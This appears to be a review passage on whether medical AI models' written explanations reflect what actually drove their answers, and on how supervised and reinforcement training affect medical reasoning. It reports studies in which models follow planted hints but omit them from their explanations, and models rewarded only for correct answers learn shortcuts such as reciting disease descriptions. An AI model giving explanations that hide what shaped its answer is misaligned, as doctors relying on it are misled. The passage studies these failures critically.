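Researchers test faithfulness by changing something in the input, then checking whether the explanation mentions what changed the answer. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) added a line such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B" to 100 MedQA exam questions. Without hints, the three models they tested answered 86 to 92 percent of the questions correctly.

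| Model | Correct without a hint | Chose the wrong option when the hint named it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% |

The hint appeared in about half of Claude's explanations in these cases, but in almost none of ChatGPT's or Gemini's. Following a user's hint may be reasonable, but an explanation that omits it is unfaithful because the hint changed the answer. This result is the clearest evidence of unfaithful medical explanations, since the patient's details stayed the same.

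The omission may be worse in the explanation a doctor sees than in the model's longer reasoning trace. *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) examines models that write such a trace before their visible response. The researchers planted misleading material in 1,153 questions, and the traces mentioned it far more often than the responses did. Models were less likely to mention a bare claim about the answer than false clinical evidence. Some responses that didn't mention the planted material may have come from models that had ignored it.

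Explanations can also omit patient details that influenced the model's answer. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) compares how much each detail affects a model's answer with how often its explanations mention that detail. In one question, Claude's explanations omitted the most influential detail 84 percent of the time, yet always mentioned the physical examination, which had almost no effect. GPT-4o did better on a question where the vital signs and examination had the greatest effect, mentioning the vital signs 100 percent of the time and the examination 92 percent. Faithfulness varies between models and between questions.

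A second kind of test removes the details that an explanation cites. Afolabi and colleagues hid the part of the question behind each reasoning step, one at a time, and only about 10 percent of these removals changed the answer. In *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026) had six models name the concepts behind their answers to 150 MedQA questions, then deleted those concepts from the questions. The answer changed after 23.3 percent of deletions overall, and about as often for MedGemma. The rate was 21.2 percent when the original answer was right and 39.8 percent when it was wrong.

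If a model's correct answers rarely change when a finding is removed, that is only weak evidence that its explanations are unfaithful. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and later justify them in clinical language. A more ordinary explanation is that correct answers tend to be better supported than wrong ones, and a well-supported diagnosis should survive the loss of one finding. A doctor who diagnosed pneumonia from a fever, a cough and a white patch on the X-ray would still diagnose it without the cough.

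A changed answer doesn't prove faithfulness either, because some changes may be random. One of the six models, OpenBioLLM, gave the same answer in only 73 percent of repeated runs of an unaltered question. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) compares two versions of each case, one with repeated findings added and one with irrelevant text added. Neither addition contains new information, but the models' next diagnosis differed between the two versions in 5.5 to 34.4 percent of comparisons.

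Deleting text from a case is more informative when it reveals a specific cue. *Auditing Evidence Use in Medical LLM Diagnosis* (2026) describes a case in which the family history mentioned myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. Removing that phrase sharply lowered the model's preference for the diagnosis and, in one pair of cases, changed its first choice. Family history is relevant to this disease, but the disease's name may have influenced the model more than the patient's symptoms did.

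Results from a third kind of test suggest that the written steps affect the answer. In *Position, Not Provenance*, Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026) edited one clinical detail in a model's chain of thought, such as whether a mass was present, and had the model continue from the edited text as if the words were its own. When the edit implied a different answer, LLaVA-Med gave that answer 73.5 percent of the time and MedGemma 61.6 percent. When the researchers presented the text as outside evidence, rewording it without changing its medical content altered very few answers.

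These models clearly use their written steps. This is compatible with the other findings because a model generates its answer from all the preceding text, so the steps can influence the answer even when they omit a hint that influenced both the steps and the answer.

The edits also made the task easy. Most of the questions in the main results had yes-or-no answers, and a chain that says there is no mass almost states the answer, so a model could repeat it with little clinical inference. The test cannot show that the original steps came from the image either. Models can describe an X-ray they were never given, and Bhowal and colleagues found that both models relied even more on the text when a grey square replaced the scan.

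### Training on worked explanations

Ordinary instruction tuning often trains models only on the final answer, so developers have tried training them on the reasoning too. In supervised training on worked explanations, each example has a question, an explanation and an answer. The model learns to predict this text one token at a time. If the explanation has 200 tokens and the answer has one, nearly all the training is on the explanation.

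The model therefore learns to write what the explanation's author would have written. Ren and colleagues consider explanations written or checked by medical experts the best source, but these are expensive. Many developers instead collect explanations from a stronger model such as GPT-4o or DeepSeek-R1. The model being trained can then learn the stronger model's mistakes and style along with its medical knowledge.

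In *OPENMEDREASON*, Baghbanzadeh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried to base the explanations on published evidence. Their June 2026 dataset has about 450,000 examples. About 196,000 are each based on a figure from a biomedical paper, its caption and the passages that discuss it. GPT-5 mini wrote a question and answer from this material. A medical model then drafted an explanation, GPT-5 mini revised it, and GPT-5 discarded explanations that the source did not support. The remaining roughly 250,000 examples came from existing medical question sets, with explanations by GPT-5 mini.

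A doctor reviewed 100 cases and judged every answer correct and every explanation faithful to the source. But the models that wrote the explanations already had the correct answers, so they were justifying known conclusions rather than reaching them as a doctor must with a new patient. Training on such text could teach a model to justify answers well without making it much better at finding them.

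### Rewarding correct answers

Reinforcement learning does not require a worked explanation. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Medical Visual Reinforcement Fine-Tuning via Perception and Reasoning Augmentation*, use a common version for medical images, which works like this:

1. The model receives an image and a question and writes several responses, each with its own reasoning.
2. A program compares each final answer with the correct one and gives 1 point for a match and 0 otherwise.
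3. Training makes the responses that scored above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.
4. A penalty keeps the model from moving too far from where it started.

Suppose the model writes eight responses and two are correct. The average score is 0.25, so the correct responses score 0.75 above it and the others 0.25 below. Every step in a correct response becomes more probable, including any that are false or irrelevant. If all eight are wrong, none scores above the average and the model learns nothing from the question. A model with a 5 percent chance of success on each try would get all eight wrong about 66 percent of the time.

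Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee that a model will generalise. *MedVLM-R1* (2025) expresses the early hope that it helps models generalise while supervised training makes them memorise, but Yang and colleagues warn that a model rewarded only for its answers can learn shortcuts. When they put descriptions of each disease in the prompt, the model often recited them in its reasoning. Rewarding this recitation made the model improve faster at first but often left it short of its best performance, so reasoning that sounded more medical did not reliably lead to better answers.

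Yang and colleagues also changed the reward for grading disease severity. An answer that is one grade off gets a quarter of a point, and one that is two grades off gets a sixteenth. This gives the model something to learn from when all its answers are wrong, and they report that the change improved performance.

In *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026) tested what information a model extracts from an image separately from how well it answers questions about it. They compared the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL with two medical models, OctoMed, which had supervised medical training, and QoQ-Med, which had reinforcement learning. For each task, they also trained a simple classifier on the output of Qwen's vision encoder to find out what information it contained. The table gives accuracy in percent on five of the twelve tasks.

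| Task | Classifier on Qwen's encoder | Qwen's answers | OctoMed's answers | QoQ-Med's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 96.2 | 13.2 | 76.0 | 14.0 |
| Pneumonia on X-rays | 92.5 | 50.5 | 86.0 | 62.4 |
| Retinal scans | 84.3 | 32.6 | 82.8 | 28.7 |
| Colon tissue | 89.1 | 26.5 | 64.5 | 34.1 |
| Eye photographs | 44.0 | 20.2 | 22.2 | 20.6 |

Qwen's encoder captured nearly everything needed to tell the blood cells apart, but Qwen named them correctly only 13 percent of the time. OctoMed's supervised training closed most of that gap. OctoMed's encoder was somewhat better than Qwen's on most tasks, but most of the gain came from connecting visual features to the right names, a useful skill that a model can acquire by learning associations. On the eye photographs, where Qwen's encoder captured much less, OctoMed's answers hardly improved.

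QoQ-Med had no consistent advantage over Qwen on these tasks. Jeddi and colleagues then ran reinforcement learning on one task at a time, starting from either Qwen or OctoMed. This training raised accuracy on the task itself and often on closely related images, such as the same organs from a different angle. Training on one type of image, such as retinal scans, did little to improve accuracy on another, such as tissue slides.

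They also gave each model 16 tries at each question and counted the question as solved if any answer was right. Reinforcement learning mainly raised accuracy on a single try, and sometimes lowered success over 16. The researchers conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable at producing answers it could already reach, while supervised training lets it reach answers it couldn't before.

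The conclusion is plausible, but getting at least one correct answer in 16 tries is a poor measure of ability on multiple-choice questions. With eight options, random guessing would succeed 88 percent of the time. A model that switched from guessing at random to repeating one wrong answer would score lower without having lost any ability.

### Perception, recall or inference?

Baghbanzadeh and colleagues used both kinds of training. They started from the same Qwen model, trained it on their explanations, then applied reinforcement learning with 5,120 more questions. The table gives accuracy in percent.

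| Test | Qwen | After training on explanations | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMedReason's own test | 47.1 | 77.4 | 78.5 |
| Slake | 62.3 | 80.5 | 85.1 |
| VQA-RAD | 67.1 | 70.5 | 72.5 |
| PathVQA | 62.9 | 63.5 | 64.1 |
| PMC-VQA | 49.6 | 55.1 | 55.2 |
| MedXpertQA (unfamiliar) | 22.6 | 26.2 | 25.0 |
| JAMA cases (unfamiliar) | 35.3 | 38.4 | 40.0 |

The paper reports that the average score rose from 49.6 to 60.1, a relative improvement of 21.2 percent. The largest gain is on a test that the developers built with the same method as the training data. Without that test, the average rises by 7 points, or 14 percent.

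On the two unfamiliar tests, the average rose by only 3.5 points, from 29.0 to 32.5. Nearly all of this came from the training on explanations. Reinforcement learning added 0.2 points, because a loss on MedXpertQA nearly cancelled a gain on the JAMA cases. This gives little support to the hope that reinforcement learning would generalise where supervised training does not. Ren and colleagues report a similar weakness more widely. They found a pronounced gap between models' exam scores and their accuracy on decisions from real hospital data.

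Baghbanzadeh and colleagues also tried to separate perception, medical knowledge and inference. They used GPT-5 mini to turn each reference explanation into a checklist of claims about what the image shows, general medical facts, and links between the evidence and the answer. A model's score for each kind of claim is the share of claims it mentions multiplied by the share of those it gets right. They repeated the test with blank images. The last column of the table is calculated from the percentage drops they report.

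| Kind of claim | Qwen, real image | Trained model, real image | Trained model, blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 34.3 | 65.2 | 38.7 |
| Medical knowledge | 34.5 | 85.0 | 67.9 |
| Inference | 43.5 | 83.1 | 56.3 |

All three scores rose, medical knowledge the most. Most of the improvement came from the model mentioning more of the claims on the checklist. Training had taught it to write in the fixed order of the reference explanations, which give the visual evidence, then its interpretation, then the answer. Following that order would help the model mention the expected points even if it understood no more medicine.

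The results with blank images suggest that this happened to some extent. The trained model scored higher on perception with blank images than Qwen did with real ones, so it was presumably inferring from the question what such an image would usually show. Its accuracy was also higher, at 58.9 percent compared with Qwen's 47.1 percent. Real images raised the trained model's accuracy by almost 20 points, so it was using them too.

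The vision encoder did not change during this training, so the rise in perception must come from the language model, which may have learned to use more of the encoder's output or to predict what the experts would mention. The evidence is strongest for better recall of relevant medical facts. It is weaker for better inference, because a model can reproduce a familiar argument from evidence to diagnosis just as it reproduces a fact.

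The main comparison doesn't include a model trained on the same questions and answers without the explanations. Adding one would show how much of the gain came from the reasoning text and how much from extra training on the questions and answers. Testing both models on cases where one decisive finding has changed would show whether the explanations had taught the model to change its conclusion when the evidence changes.
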